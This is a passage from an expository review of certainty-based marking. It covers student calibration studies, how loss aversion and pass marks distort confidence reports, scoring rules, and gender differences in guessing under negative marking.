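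The exam was open for a week, without supervision or a time limit, which weakens this evidence. A student who had checked an answer in the textbook could honestly choose level 3. That report would be accurate, but it wouldn't show how well the student judges what they remember.

Students without practice did less well. In *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022) gave 89 medical students in Ljubljana a short explanation and then 20 questions with the UCL marks. Only one of those who filled in the preliminary questionnaire had met the method before. Moodle awards a bonus to students who earn more than they would have by using the single best level for every answer, and 60% of the students got one. The other 40% gained nothing from varying their levels.

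Most students who got less than 70% or more than 90% of the answers right scored lower than they would have by choosing the same certainty level for every answer. Strong students have few marks to gain and many to lose by varying the level. Someone with 19 right out of 20 earns 51 marks by using level 3 throughout, but only 41 if they put five of the right answers at level 1. Strong students who chose lower levels may have had honest doubts, and Smrkolj and colleagues suspect that some of the best students had guessed at least one answer correctly. The students generally liked the method for revision but wanted more practice before it counted towards grades.

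In exams at the University of Otago in New Zealand, students' stated certainty had consequences but did not set their marks. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information from multiple choice question assessments* (Tweed, Stein and colleagues, 2017) covers 330 fifth-year medical students who took 20-question exams between 2011 and 2014. A member of staff explained the system at the start of the module, and the students had written guidance and practice questions. They could choose "I do not know" or give an answer with low, moderate or high certainty. High certainty meant that they would see no need to consult a colleague or a reference.

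According to the researchers' counts, 46% of answers given with low certainty were right, compared with 58% at moderate certainty and 74% at high. Accuracy rose with certainty, but about one in four of the high-certainty answers, which students saw no need to check, was wrong. Wrong answers given with high certainty were also more likely to be ones that a panel of doctors had judged unsafe for the patient.

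It is harder to tell whether these reports were honest. Students failed if they gave more than two seriously unsafe answers at high certainty, however many of their other answers were right, and they needed at least three right answers at high certainty for an "excellent" pass. A student aiming only for the best grade would therefore have chosen high certainty a few times and moderate certainty for the rest. Students chose high certainty for about five answers in twenty, which is equally consistent with that strategy and with honest reporting.

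In a later Otago study, students' certainty ratings did not count towards their results. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* (Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson, 2020) followed 737 students through four tests of 150 questions over two years. Even without a reward, answers given with more certainty were clearly more likely to be correct, especially between low and moderate certainty. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination Among Anaesthesiology and Reanimation Residents* (2026), a survey that asked trainee anaesthetists whether they were confident in each answer, found a similar pattern.

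| Group | Effect of confidence on the result | Right at low | Right at middle | Right at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne practice exam | UCL marks | 44–47% | 70–72% | 90–91% |
| Otago module exams | Pass and fail rules | 46% | 58% | 74% |
| Otago progress tests | None | 38% | 63% | 84% |
| Anaesthesia survey | None | 63% (not confident) | no such level | 91% |

The rows should not be ranked against each other, because the questions, the wording of the levels and the supervision all differed. The survey's figures also do not establish its conclusion that the trainees were underconfident. They were right on 81% of answers and confident in 64%, but a doctor who says "confident" only when almost certain will honestly say it less often than they are right. Half of the trainees still made at least one confident error.

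### Weak students and feedback

Students who know least often expect to do much better than they do. Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, asked 176 psychology students at an American university to predict their grade just before each of four exams and to rate their confidence in the prediction. The weakest students overpredicted most. By the fourth exam, after seeing three sets of results, they were still about as confident in their predictions as at the start. Across the classes as a whole, predictions came closer to results, but in the first class this was because exam scores had gone up.

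Karaca and colleagues take the steady confidence as evidence that weak students believed their predictions. That is plausible, though nobody rewarded accurate predictions, and earlier research suggests that students partly predict the grade they hope for. Predicting an overall grade is also a different task from judging one answer at a time.

Weak students may have a poor idea of their overall result and still know which of their answers are most likely to be wrong. In the Otago module exams, 159 students scored between 8 and 11 out of 20, below the expected standard of 12. Their odds of being right were about four times as high at high certainty as at low certainty. Among the 20 students who scored below 8, the odds were almost the same at moderate and high certainty, although a group that small could hide a real difference. Tweed and colleagues think it helped to ask students whether they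 would need to look something up, which doctors do routinely, instead of asking for a probability.

Evidence that feedback corrects misjudgement is limited. After each progress test, Otago students saw what share of their answers was correct at each certainty level. Tweed and colleagues counted a student as judging adequately if the share correct rose significantly with certainty, and if the share correct at high certainty was not significantly below that of everyone who sat the test. Students met both conditions in 87% of results. Over the two years, 7.2% of students went from failing to meeting them and 5.6% went the other way, which is no real difference.

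That measure may miss some improvement, because it compares students partly with each other. In all three year groups, students used high certainty more in the second year, and the share of those answers that were correct rose by two or three percentage points. Another year of medical study may fully explain both changes. The feedback arrived two weeks after the test closed and did not show students which answers they had got wrong, whereas UCL students saw each mistake at once.

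People can also become surer of their mistakes after feedback and study. Luetsch and Burrows (2016), in *Certainty rating in pre-and post-tests of study modules*, tested 29 Australian pharmacists before and after each of five modules. The first test directed them to the relevant study material without giving the answers. Confidence in right answers rose, but on about 8% of questions the pharmacists ended up wrong and more certain than before. It seems sensible to give the right answers after the second test, as this course did.

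None of these studies randomly withheld the feedback from some students. A teacher could do this fairly easily by telling a random half of a class what share of their answers were right at each confidence level, telling the other half only their total mark, and then comparing the two groups' confidence reports on the next test.

### Why good figures do not prove honesty

The share right at each level reflects both misjudgement and misreporting, and the two errors can cancel.

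A student, Carla, might feel 92% sure of a set of answers when only 75% of them are right. By her own estimate she should choose level 3, but she fears losing 6 marks for a wrong answer and chooses level 2. Her teacher sees that 75% of her level 2 answers are right, in the middle of the proper range, and so can't tell that she overestimated her knowledge and then understated her confidence. She also averages 1 mark an answer, when honest reporting would have earned her 0.75. If feedback later lowers her confidence to a realistic 75% but she still fears losing marks, she may drop to level 1 and earn fewer marks even though her judgement has improved.

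Averages across a class can hide errors in the same way. If half the students use level 3 too cautiously and get 95% of those answers right, while the other half use it too freely and get 75% right, the class figure is a reassuring 85%. Students who choose level 3 more often also count for more in that figure.

Even an individual student's accuracy at level 3, the top level, can mislead. A student who gets 99% of those answers right may choose level 3 as soon as their confidence reaches 80% but know the subject very well, or may wait until their confidence reaches 95%. Accuracy at level 2 is a better clue. If 89% of the answers there are right, as with Gardner-Medwin's underconfident student, many of them belonged at level 3.

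### Separating misjudging from misreporting

One way to separate the errors is to randomly assign students to different marking schemes and see whether their answers differ. Half the class could take a test with the usual marks while the other half loses 11 marks, instead of 6, for a wrong answer at level 3. For the second group, moving up from level 2 risks nine marks to gain one, so level 3 is the better choice only when they are more than 90% sure. Students who report what they believe should move from level 3 to level 2 wherever they feel between 80% and 90% sure, even if those feelings are badly calibrated. Students who choose level 3 out of pride, or who go by the word "high" and ignore the marks, will hardly move. This comparison can't identify everyone, since a student who is sincerely certain of everything won't move either.

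Doubling every mark is a useful second test. This leaves the thresholds at 67% and 80%, so honest reports should stay the same. If students become more cautious, their reports reflect the size of the possible loss as well as their beliefs.

None of the classroom studies described so far assigned mark schemes at random. Gardner-Medwin's trial of softer penalties came closest to the first test. The beginners' choices fitted the old thresholds better than the new ones, but he had no randomly chosen comparison group. The UCL comparison of practice with exams resembles the second test, because the thresholds stayed the same while the stakes rose. The students' reports changed, which suggests that some misreported on at least one of the two occasions, but it doesn't establish this because their knowledge and the questions changed too.

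Another approach is to compare rewarded reports of confidence with unrewarded ones. In the laboratory study *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2016) measured people's confidence in their own performance in two ways. They asked people directly, with no reward for accuracy, and they also found out what sum of money each person would accept in place of a bet that paid out if they had performed well enough. Someone who values £7 and a bet that could pay £10 equally seems to be about 70% sure that they performed well enough, provided that risk itself doesn't bother them.

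When Murad and colleagues asked people to state their confidence without a reward, people were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. When money depended on their answers, they were underconfident in general. That underconfidence shrank once the researchers allowed for each person's attitude to risk, which they had measured separately, so part of what looked like poor judgement was a reluctance to gamble. However, the two methods differed in the task as well as the reward, since people stated a figure in the first and chose between a bet and a sum of money in the second.

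A teacher could choose half the questions at random and tell students that their confidence reports will count only on those. A student who uses level 3 freely when the reports don't count, but avoids it when they do, is probably understating their confidence on the marked questions. The unmarked reports are an imperfect standard because students have no reason to take care over them, although they also have no reason to lie.

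A third design is to control what people know. If an experimenter tells someone that two of four options are wrong, and they know nothing else, their chance of being right is 50%. A report of 80% would then be hard to attribute to uncertain memory. In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys gave people partial information in this general way to compare the reliability of scoring methods. They found that scores based on probabilities or rankings were more reliable than plain right-or-wrong marking. The same design would also suit a test of whether people report their confidence honestly.

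### Signs of failure

A student who chooses level 3 for every answer and gets more than 80% right may simply know the subject. They may also have seen the questions before. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin warn that reusing published questions becomes a more serious problem under this marking, because students who remember an answer have good reason to be sure of it. A student who gets 70% right would have earned more at level 2. The teacher should check that they know about the 6-mark penalty, then give them more practice.

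An exam paper with every answer at level 1 can come from a student who knows little, is afraid of penalties or can't be bothered to choose. The share of correct answers also helps to tell these apart. A student who gets 90% right earns an average of 0.9 marks an answer at level 1, instead of 2.1 at level 3. If the same student spreads answers sensibly over the levels in an unmarked quiz, they can judge what they know but are hiding that judgement in the exam.

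When a class doesn't use the middle level, the marks are the first thing to check. The Tehran students earned 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and 0, -1 or -2 for a wrong one. Each step up risked one mark to gain one, so both thresholds were at 50% and the middle level was never better than both of the others. Rashidi and colleagues explained these marks carefully, but with this scheme a clear explanation only helps students see that they should skip the middle level. Rare use of level 2 is less worrying under the UCL marks, since a student who always avoids it gives up at most a quarter of a mark per answer.

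If students are right about equally often at all three confidence levels, they are either choosing levels carelessly or can't tell their good answers from their bad ones. A single question can also distort the figures. When many otherwise careful students are confident and wrong on the same question, its wording or the teaching may be at fault. Luetsch and Burrows used confident errors as one trigger for reviewing questions and course material.

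## Allowing for attitudes to risk

A student can understand the UCL marks, judge every answer accurately and still choose a lower level than the thresholds recommend. The 67% and 80% thresholds come from comparing average marks, so they suit a student who wants the highest average and doesn't mind how much the marks vary. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) explain in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* that proper scoring rules, as researchers usually apply them, are valid only for people who maximise expected value. A student who dreads losing marks, or who needs a particular total, may serve their own goals better by reporting a confidence level that doesn't match what they believe.

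### When a lost mark hurts more than a gained mark pleases

Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose a student, Dan, minds losing one mark as much as he enjoys gaining two. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds one mark if he is right, but the two marks he would lose if wrong feel like four. The move appeals to him only at odds of 4:1 or better, when he is at least 80% confident. Moving from level 2 to level 3 risks another four marks for one more mark. Those four feel like eight, so he needs odds of at least 8:1, or about 89% confidence.

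If Dan is 85% sure of an answer, level 3 would earn him 1.65 marks on average and level 2 would earn 1.4. If he counts losses double, level 3 feels worth 0.75 and level 2 1.1, so he picks level 2 and gives up 0.25 marks on average. His teacher, who reads level 2 as a confidence between 67% and 80%, underestimates how sure he was.

If a student multiplies every loss by λ (the Greek letter lambda), the two thresholds become 2λ/(1 + 2λ) and 4λ/(1 + 4λ):

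| Weight on a lost mark (λ) | Level 2 appeals above | Level 3 appeals above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 67% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 89% |
| 3 | 86% | 92% |

This caution lowers Dan's marks only modestly, but the difference can matter near a grade boundary. If his confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 100% over 250 true-false questions, honest reports would earn him about 321 marks on average. His cautious reports would earn about 298, or 7% less than a classmate with the same knowledge and no loss aversion.

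### One question or the whole exam

The more familiar explanation for caution is risk aversion, which means preferring a safer outcome to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average. It should have little effect on a long exam if students care about their total, because good and bad luck largely cancel out across the questions.

A student who is 85% sure of each of 250 answers would score 62 more marks on average by choosing level 3 throughout than by choosing level 2. On a single question, level 2 scores better if the answer is wrong, which has a 15% chance. Over the whole exam, level 2 scores better only if more than 50 answers are wrong, which has about a 1% chance. This assumes that the errors are independent. If one misconception lies behind 30 of the answers, they may all be wrong together, making the total riskier than the calculation suggests.

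We can also work out how much a given dislike of risk should move the thresholds. Suppose a student would only just accept a coin toss between losing 50 marks from their exam total and gaining 60. If their attitude to risk is the same whatever their total, their threshold for level 3 rises from 80% to only about 80.3%. A student would reach Dan's threshold of 89% through risk aversion alone only if they would refuse a coin toss that might lose them seven marks, no matter how many they could win. Hardly anyone would refuse every such bet in an exam with a maximum of 750 marks.

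*Student Performance and Loss Aversion* (Karle, Engelmann and Peitz, 2020) relies on the economist Matthew Rabin's general version of this argument. If risk aversion alone made people refuse small gambles, they would also refuse absurdly favourable large ones.

Strong caution in a long exam therefore needs another explanation. Students may think about one question at a time and feel each possible loss separately. Dan's behaviour depends on this habit too, since a student who thought only about a total of around 300 marks would have little reason to treat a single wrong answer as a fall below zero. Students may instead be aiming for a particular total, such as a pass mark. They may also feel less sure than they should, in which case their cautious reports are honest.

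### Pass marks and prizes

Suppose a student reaches the last question three marks short of a pass. Only a right answer at level 3 earns three marks, so level 3 is the best choice even for a wild guess. A student who has exactly reached the pass mark should choose level 1, even when 99% sure, because a wrong answer at that level loses no marks. Both students misreport their confidence, but their choices are rational because they care about passing rather than their average mark.

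Students rarely know their running total during an exam, but they can plan ahead. Consider a test of ten true-false questions with a pass mark of 12, and a student who is 60% sure of every answer. The honest choice is level 1, which earns six marks on average and never more than ten, so a student who answers honestly is certain to fail. Choosing level 2 throughout earns only four marks on average, but the student passes with eight or more right answers, which happens about 17% of the time. The gamble is much less attractive in a longer test. With 100 such questions and a pass mark of 120, the student would need 80 right answers, and the gamble would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

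A prize for the top mark encourages overclaiming even among good students. If 30 equally able students are each 75% sure of every answer in a 20-question test, and all report honestly at level 2, each has one chance in 30 of winning. A student who switches to level 3 for every answer lowers their average total from 20 marks to 15 but raises their chance of winning to about 16%. With 18 right answers, that student earns 42 marks, more than the maximum of 40 at level 2. If the others work this out and do the same, everyone claims level 3 and the examiner learns nothing from the confidence reports.

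Turkey's university admission exam offers some evidence of this kind of behaviour under ordinary negative marking. Each question had five options, and a right answer earned one mark while a wrong one lost a quarter, so students who were more than 20% sure of an answer would gain marks on average by giving it. Writing on VoxEU, a website for economic research, Akyol, Key and Krishna estimate how sure students had to be before they answered. The strongest students needed to be about 26% or 27% sure, as if they weighed lost marks 1.4 or 1.5 times as heavily as gained ones. Weaker students needed less certainty. The economists suggest that top students feared losing a place at a good university, while weaker students had more reason to gamble because their expected score might not win them a place at all. The pattern fits that explanation, but the estimates come from a model of students' answers,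 since the exam did not ask how confident they were.

Examiners can weaken these incentives by making each extra mark count about equally towards the final result, and by not offering prizes for rank. Keeping the pass mark secret also makes it harder to aim for, though students can still guess roughly where it will be.

### Personality in the reports

Psychologists noticed early on that confidence reports reflect temperament as well as knowledge. In Frances Swineford's 1938 study, *The Measurement of a Personality Trait*, students chose how much credit to claim for each test answer. Swineford treated habitually claiming high credit for wrong answers as a tendency to gamble. But a student who does this may sincerely believe the wrong answers, so the measure mixes misjudged confidence with a taste for risk.

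In the late 1960s, Malcolm Slakter avoided much of this problem by including nonsense questions, which had no right answer, in tests that penalised errors. A student who attempted many of them was probably more willing to take risks, though some students may just not have noticed that the questions were nonsense. Jacobs (1971) looked for traits that accompany unwarranted confidence, and Hansen (1971) examined what besides knowledge affects results on tests that ask for probabilities.

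#### Loss aversion and blank answers

Karle and colleagues measured students' attitudes to loss three months before an exam, which is a better design than inferring them from the exam answers. In a first-term economics class in Germany, they offered students coin tosses that could win €4 or lose between €0.60 and €4. Of the 646 students, 158 refused to risk €1.20 for a chance of €4 and were counted as strongly loss-averse. To measure ordinary risk aversion, the researchers had students choose between a sure sum and a coin toss that could win money but not lose any.

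The exam gave 3 marks for a right answer, 1 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering risked one mark to gain two, so it raised a student's expected mark if their confidence was above 33%. For a student who weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains and thinks of the blank's one mark as already earned, the threshold is λ/(λ + 2), or 50% when losses count double.

After allowing for gender, age, subject and scores on a short reasoning test, Karle and colleagues found that strongly loss-averse students answered about two fewer of the 29 usable questions than the least loss-averse students. They also scored about three marks lower, out of a possible 87. Ordinary risk aversion did not explain who answered, which is what Rabin's argument would predict.

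The difference in blanks is stronger evidence than the difference in scores. Strongly loss-averse students gave about 1.7 fewer right answers, so for their two extra blanks to explain the whole gap, they would have had to get more than 80% of those questions right. Students did about that well on the questions they answered, but they were unlikely to do as well on questions that made them hesitate. Some of the gap probably reflects differences in knowledge that the reasoning test missed, a possibility Karle and colleagues take seriously. They found that, among students from outside economics and business, the moderately loss-averse were right more often when they answered, as we would expect if these students were skipping doubtful questions. The strongly loss-averse showed no clear difference.

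The examiners set the pass mark and most grade boundaries after the exam, so students had little chance to aim for them. The top grade was an exception, because students knew they would get it with at most one wrong answer. This may be why many economics and business students answered all or nearly all of the questions.

#### Confidence with and without money

Murad and colleagues used bets to measure confidence, and their results show how far attitudes to risk can distort a rewarded report. Participants judged which of two cities had more people, and 40 of them were then offered bets. If their choices are taken at face value, their confidence was 21.2 percentage points below the share of answers that were right. Almost half of them appeared to be less than 50% confident on average, which makes little sense with only two options.

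To measure attitudes to risk, Murad and colleagues had everyone choose between guaranteed sums and lotteries with stated odds. The typical participant treated high probabilities as if they were lower, so a 90% chance of £10 seemed worth less than £9. Adjusting for each person's lottery choices reduced the underconfidence to 8.6 points. More than half of the apparent underconfidence therefore came from how people respond to gambles.

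Forty-six people simply stated a percentage and were not paid for their reports, so caution brought them no benefit. Those more willing to take risks in the lotteries still tended to report higher confidence. A person's success rate did not predict their average confidence. The group was small, but the result counts against the assumption that cautious people hide their real confidence. Some of them may feel less sure in the first place, perhaps because the same pessimism affects both their judgement and their choice of gambles.

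### Changing the marks or the number of questions

Smaller penalties can offset loss aversion, but only if the examiner knows how strong it is. For Dan, who counts losses double, halving the UCL penalties to 0, -1 and -3 would restore the thresholds of 67% for level 2 and 80% for level 3. A classmate with no loss aversion would then have thresholds of 50% and 67%, and would rightly choose level 3 when only 70% sure. No single set of penalties can make a given level indicate the same confidence for both students.

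Mild loss aversion may also help explain why beginners kept closer to the original thresholds under Gardner-Medwin's softer penalties of 0, -1 and -4. Under those marks, someone who weighs losses one and a half times as heavily as gains would have thresholds of 60% and 82%, instead of 50% and 75%.

Softer penalties can make scores less accurate. In Akyol, Key and Krishna's simulation of the Turkish exam, raising the penalty from a quarter of a mark to a full mark improved the selection of able students about as much as lengthening the test from 45 to 70 questions. The simulation allowed for the students' estimated caution, which was slight. A class with stronger loss aversion might gain less from a harsher penalty.

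Shrinking all the marks in proportion would not help Dan. He compares losses with gains, and halving both leaves his thresholds at 80% and 89%. For the same reason, a teacher who tests a class by doubling every mark will not detect students like him.

An examiner could instead add six marks to every possible result, including a blank, so that no answer scores below zero. This leaves the best choice unchanged for a student who maximises their average mark. It would remove Dan's caution if he then saw every result as a gain, but he might treat the six marks as already his and still fear losing them. The German exam also had no negative marks, yet the loss-averse students left more questions blank.

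Using many questions with small stakes is a safer choice. It reduces the effect of luck on the total, which deals with ordinary risk aversion and makes gambling for a pass less worthwhile. It won't by itself stop students from dreading each loss separately. Teachers could counter that habit during practice by showing students how many marks they lost through caution over the last 50 or 100 questions. Some caution is still likely to remain, as it did in UCL exams after extensive practice.

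### Correcting the reports afterwards

Researchers can leave the marks unchanged and try to work out what a cautious person really believed. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues do this using reports about events with known probabilities. If someone reports 70% when they know that the chance is 80%, the researcher can read their later reports of 70% as a belief of 80%. With enough known probabilities, the researcher can draw a curve for each person and use it to convert all their reports. *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions of "A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians"* includes whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 among the experiment's uncertain events.

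The conversion works only if different beliefs produce different reports. A very cautious person might report 50% for every answer they think is 40% to 60% likely to be right, and no curve can then recover the original belief. The UCL scheme has only three levels, which makes this problem much worse.

Correcting confidence reports for attitudes to risk is useful in research on groups. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2024), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy*, argue that anyone who pays people for their confidence reports on an intelligence test must also account for their attitudes to risk. The case for correcting individual exam marks is weak. Murad and colleagues needed 25 tables of 20 lottery choices from each participant, and the corrected figures were noisier than the percentages people gave when simply asked. On average across the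 questions, both kinds of report missed the actual success rate by 10 to 12 percentage points.

A corrected exam would also give different marks to two students who chose the same answers and the same certainty levels, because one had been more cautious in an earlier exercise. Students who knew this could deliberately understate the known probabilities in that exercise so that the examiner would later adjust their confidence upwards.

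### Paying in chances of a prize

Economists have found a way to make honest reports best, in theory, whatever a person's attitude to risk. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) introduced a method in which a better report brings a better chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of more money or marks. Because the person either wins the prize or doesn't, with no middling outcome for a cautious person to prefer, anyone who wants the prize should try to maximise the chance of winning it.

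*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a version in which a computer picked a red or a blue urn and participants reported a probability *r* that it was red. Their chance of winning $8 was 1 - (1 - *r*)² if the urn was red and 1 - *r*² if it was blue. When the true probability of red is 80%, an honest report gives an 84% chance of winning overall. A report of 70% gives 83%, and a report of 60% gives 80%.

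Danz and colleagues told participants the true probability, so they only had to repeat it. They also told everyone that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning the prize. Participants who saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report gave a false figure 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%.

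The false reports in the informed group tended to be too close to 50%, and participants' risk aversion did not predict them. A person who reports a 70% chance of red instead of the true 80% raises their chance of winning by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 points if it is red. This can look attractive to someone who overlooks that red is four times as likely. One participant wrote that they mostly stayed near 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

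Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall probability of winning. False reports fell to 32.5%, a drop that could be due to chance, but they no longer tended towards 50%. A further group learned the probabilities gradually from feedback after each round, and their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

*Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a more recent comparison in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that complex payment methods did not always produce better data than asking people without rewarding them for accuracy.

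Rewarding students with chances of winning would be hard to defend in an exam, since a random draw would decide part of the result. It might suit a practice quiz with a small prize, but this formula is the quadratic rule that rewards deliberate mistakes, so the examiner would have to add an extra chance of winning for each right answer.

The Pittsburgh results also complicate the usual advice to explain the marks fully. Hiding the marks would be a poor response in an exam, because students are entitled to know how they can lose marks and would soon discover the penalties anyway. The Pittsburgh participants had an unusually easy task, as they could trust the advice and copy a number, while exam students must judge their own answers. A teacher can still avoid presenting the mark table as a set of gambles. It may help to begin with the thresholds, such as "choose level 3 if you are more than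 80% sure", and then use totals from a long practice exercise to show students why following them raises their marks.

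## Checking for differences between men and women

Caution lowers a student's marks under any scheme that penalises errors. If women are on average more cautious than men, they could score lower with the same knowledge, and examiners should check for this before the marks count. Most of the research concerns negative marking, where students either answer or leave a blank. Those results are not direct evidence about certainty-based marking, because it gives students a different choice. Under the UCL scheme, a cautious student can still answer at level 1, which earns one mark if the answer is right and loses none if it is wrong.

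Caution still loses students marks. Suppose a student counts losses double. On a five-option question worth 1 mark, with a quarter-mark penalty, this student answers only when more than 33% sure, although answering gains marks on average above 20%. This caution lowers their expected mark on a question by at most 0.17. Under the UCL marks, it can lower their expected mark by up to 0.44 on a question worth 3, which is a similar share of the top mark (about 0.15). The main difference is that the examiner can count how many of the cautious answers were right under the UCL marks, whereas a blank may hide a good answer or no idea at all.

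### Answering or leaving a blank

For *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019) worked with the organisers of a maths contest for school students in the Madrid region and analysed 9,906 test papers from three years. Each test had 25 questions with five options each. A right answer earned 5 points and a wrong answer earned nothing. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions and 1 point on the last 12. A blind guess averaged 1 point, so leaving a blank never gave a higher average score than answering.

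| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks in the first 13 questions | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Blanks in the last 12 questions | 4.51 | 5.40 |
| Score on the first 13, as a share of the maximum | 45.4% | 40.7% |
| Score on the last 12, as a share of the maximum | 38.8% | 34.5% |

After allowing for school, age group, maths grade and experience of the contest, girls left more blanks than boys by 0.17 standard deviations in the first part. The gap widened by another 0.14 in the second part, where blanks earned a point. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because girls did not fall further behind in the second part of the three previous contests, which had one rule throughout. The widening was 0.26 standard deviations among the stronger contestants and not significant among the weaker ones. It was also larger at ages 16 and 17 than at 10 and 11.

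The effect on scores is less clear. Iriberri and Rey-Biel estimate that girls' shortfall grew from 0.22 standard deviations in the first part to 0.26 in the second, where blanks earned a point. That increase is only just statistically significant. Girls also lost about 11 more places in rankings of up to roughly 1,000. But as a share of the maximum score, the gap went from 4.7 percentage points to 4.4. It widened only relative to the spread of scores, which was narrower in the second part. Although the contest is good evidence that girls guess less, it is only weak evidence that this hurt their results much.

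A change of rules in South Africa had a clearer effect on marks. The University of the Witwatersrand stopped using negative marking in its first-year microeconomics tests in 2013. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, Hartford and Spearman (2014) compared that year's 1,339 students with the previous year's 1,111. Women's average rose from 46.5% to 52.1%, and men's from 49.9% to 53.2%. Negative marking therefore seems to have lowered women's average by about 2.2 percentage points more than men's.

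These were different students in different years, so something else could have changed. However, the gap between men and women did not change significantly in a maths course that kept negative marking in both years. The estimate was almost the same, at 2.3 points, after allowing for school marks and other characteristics.

Hartford and Spearman put more emphasis on the result for the top of the class, where the extra loss for women seemed to reach about 7 points. That result is less reliable. With school marks taken into account, the extra loss is about 2 points at every level of performance. They argue that school marks partly stand in for gender and so hide the real pattern, but the strongest students in the two years may simply have differed. They also treated each student's three test results as separate observations, which may make all these estimates look more certain than they are.

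In 2020, Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski published a comparison of results from Chile's national university admission exam before and after it dropped penalties for wrong answers. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, who cite an earlier draft, report that the penalties had significantly widened the performance gap between men and women.

Studies of Turkey's admission exam disagree about how much gender matters. On VoxEU, Akyol, Key and Krishna estimate that the strongest men answered once they were about 26% sure and the strongest women once they were about 27% sure. The difference affects few questions, and a woman who skips one because her confidence falls between those figures loses only about 0.08 marks on average. When the economists simulated the exam without penalties for wrong answers, the proportion of men among the top scorers hardly changed.

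Atwater and Saygin (2020), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess on High-Stakes Standardized Tests*, found a larger difference in behaviour. They studied first-time exam takers from a random sample of 10,000 applicants from 2008. For each student, they calculated what share of the questions not answered correctly had been left blank. Among students specialising in maths and science, this share averaged 41% and was 6.5 percentage points higher for women than for comparable men. The gap was 9.1 points in the harder maths section. Students in the two other academic tracks showed no significant gap.

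A student who makes many careless mistakes will look more willing to guess on this measure than they really are. The two Turkish results may still be compatible. At least some of the simulations on VoxEU concern ability in social science, whereas Atwater and Saygin found a gap among maths and science students. The difference could also be small on average but larger in a single subject.

### Choosing a confidence level

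There is less evidence on graded confidence. *Knowledge self-monitoring, efficiency, and determinants of self-confidence statement in multiple choice questions* (Tabibzadeh, Mullaert and colleagues, 2020) analyses 106,806 answers that 842 medical students in Paris gave in 12 tests. Students could label each answer A ("very confident"), B ("moderately confident") or C ("not confident"). The researchers had personal details for 734 of the students, 65% of whom were women.

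The differences are reported as odds ratios. The odds of choosing a level are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it, and a ratio of 1 means that men and women have the same odds. After adjustment for the difficulty of the question, the student's grade and other factors, men's odds of choosing B were 0.89 times women's (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.96), and their odds of choosing C were 1.15 times women's (1.01 to 1.32). Gender was not significantly linked to choosing A.

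These differences are small. If women chose B for 40% of their answers, a ratio of 0.89 would mean that comparable men chose it for about 37%. If women chose C for 10%, comparable men would choose it for about 11%.

Tabibzadeh and colleagues interpret this as a confidence gap. To explain why men chose C, the lowest level, more often, they suggest that B may reflect less confidence than C, since admitting ignorance takes good self-assessment. That seems strained, because students were told the opposite. A simpler reading is that men and women claimed high confidence about equally often, and men were slightly readier to admit low confidence. Men also seemed more likely to be very confident and completely wrong, but this difference disappeared after adjustment.

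The marks themselves were better than many teachers' schemes. On questions with one right option, they worked as follows:

| Confidence | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Pays best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, not confident | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 50% |
| B, moderately confident | 1 | 0 | 50% to 60% |
| A, very confident | 1.2 | -0.3 | above 60% |

Moving from C to B risks 0.2 marks to gain 0.2, and moving from B to A risks 0.3 to gain 0.2. The thresholds rise, so this part of the scheme is proper, and a right answer always earns more than a wrong one at the same level. But B is the best choice only between 50% and 60% confidence, and at 55% it beats C by just 0.02 marks and A by 0.025 on average. Few people would call themselves "very confident" at 61%, so students who went by the wording of the levels would often have chosen one that earned fewer marks.

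Most of the questions could have several right options and gave part marks for nearly right answers. On these, level A always gives the highest expected mark when the answer is more than 56% likely to be completely right. Below that, the best level also depends on how many mistakes the student expects to have made.

Two further rules weakened the incentives. Students did not have to state their confidence, and the university counted whichever test grade was higher, with or without the confidence adjustment. On a one-question test, the honest choice for a student who is 55% sure of the answer is B, which adds nothing to the ordinary mark. But A adds 0.2 if the answer is right, and the university ignores the penalty if it is wrong, so A becomes the better choice. This probably mattered less in practice, because the median adjustment was a gain of 1 point on a 20-point grade, and a student who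 expects a net gain can still expect to lose some of it by overclaiming.

The odds ratios therefore describe how men and women used a slightly unusual scale when their choices had limited consequences. They compare how often men and women chose each certainty level, not how often their answers at that level were correct, so they can't show whether either group was too cautious.

#### One token or eighty

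Harrison and colleagues directly tested whether letting people express confidence changes how women compare with men. They gave Georgia State University students a well-known intelligence test of 36 visual puzzles, in which the students chose which of eight pieces completed each pattern.

One group of 95 people had a single token to place on one piece. A second group had 80 tokens to spread over the eight pieces as they liked. The published article lists 82 people in this second group in a table but 92 in the text. Both groups saw the puzzles in order of increasing difficulty. Two other groups saw them in scrambled order, 67 people with a single token and 61 with 80 tokens. A baseline group of 55 took the test on paper and was paid a flat $5.

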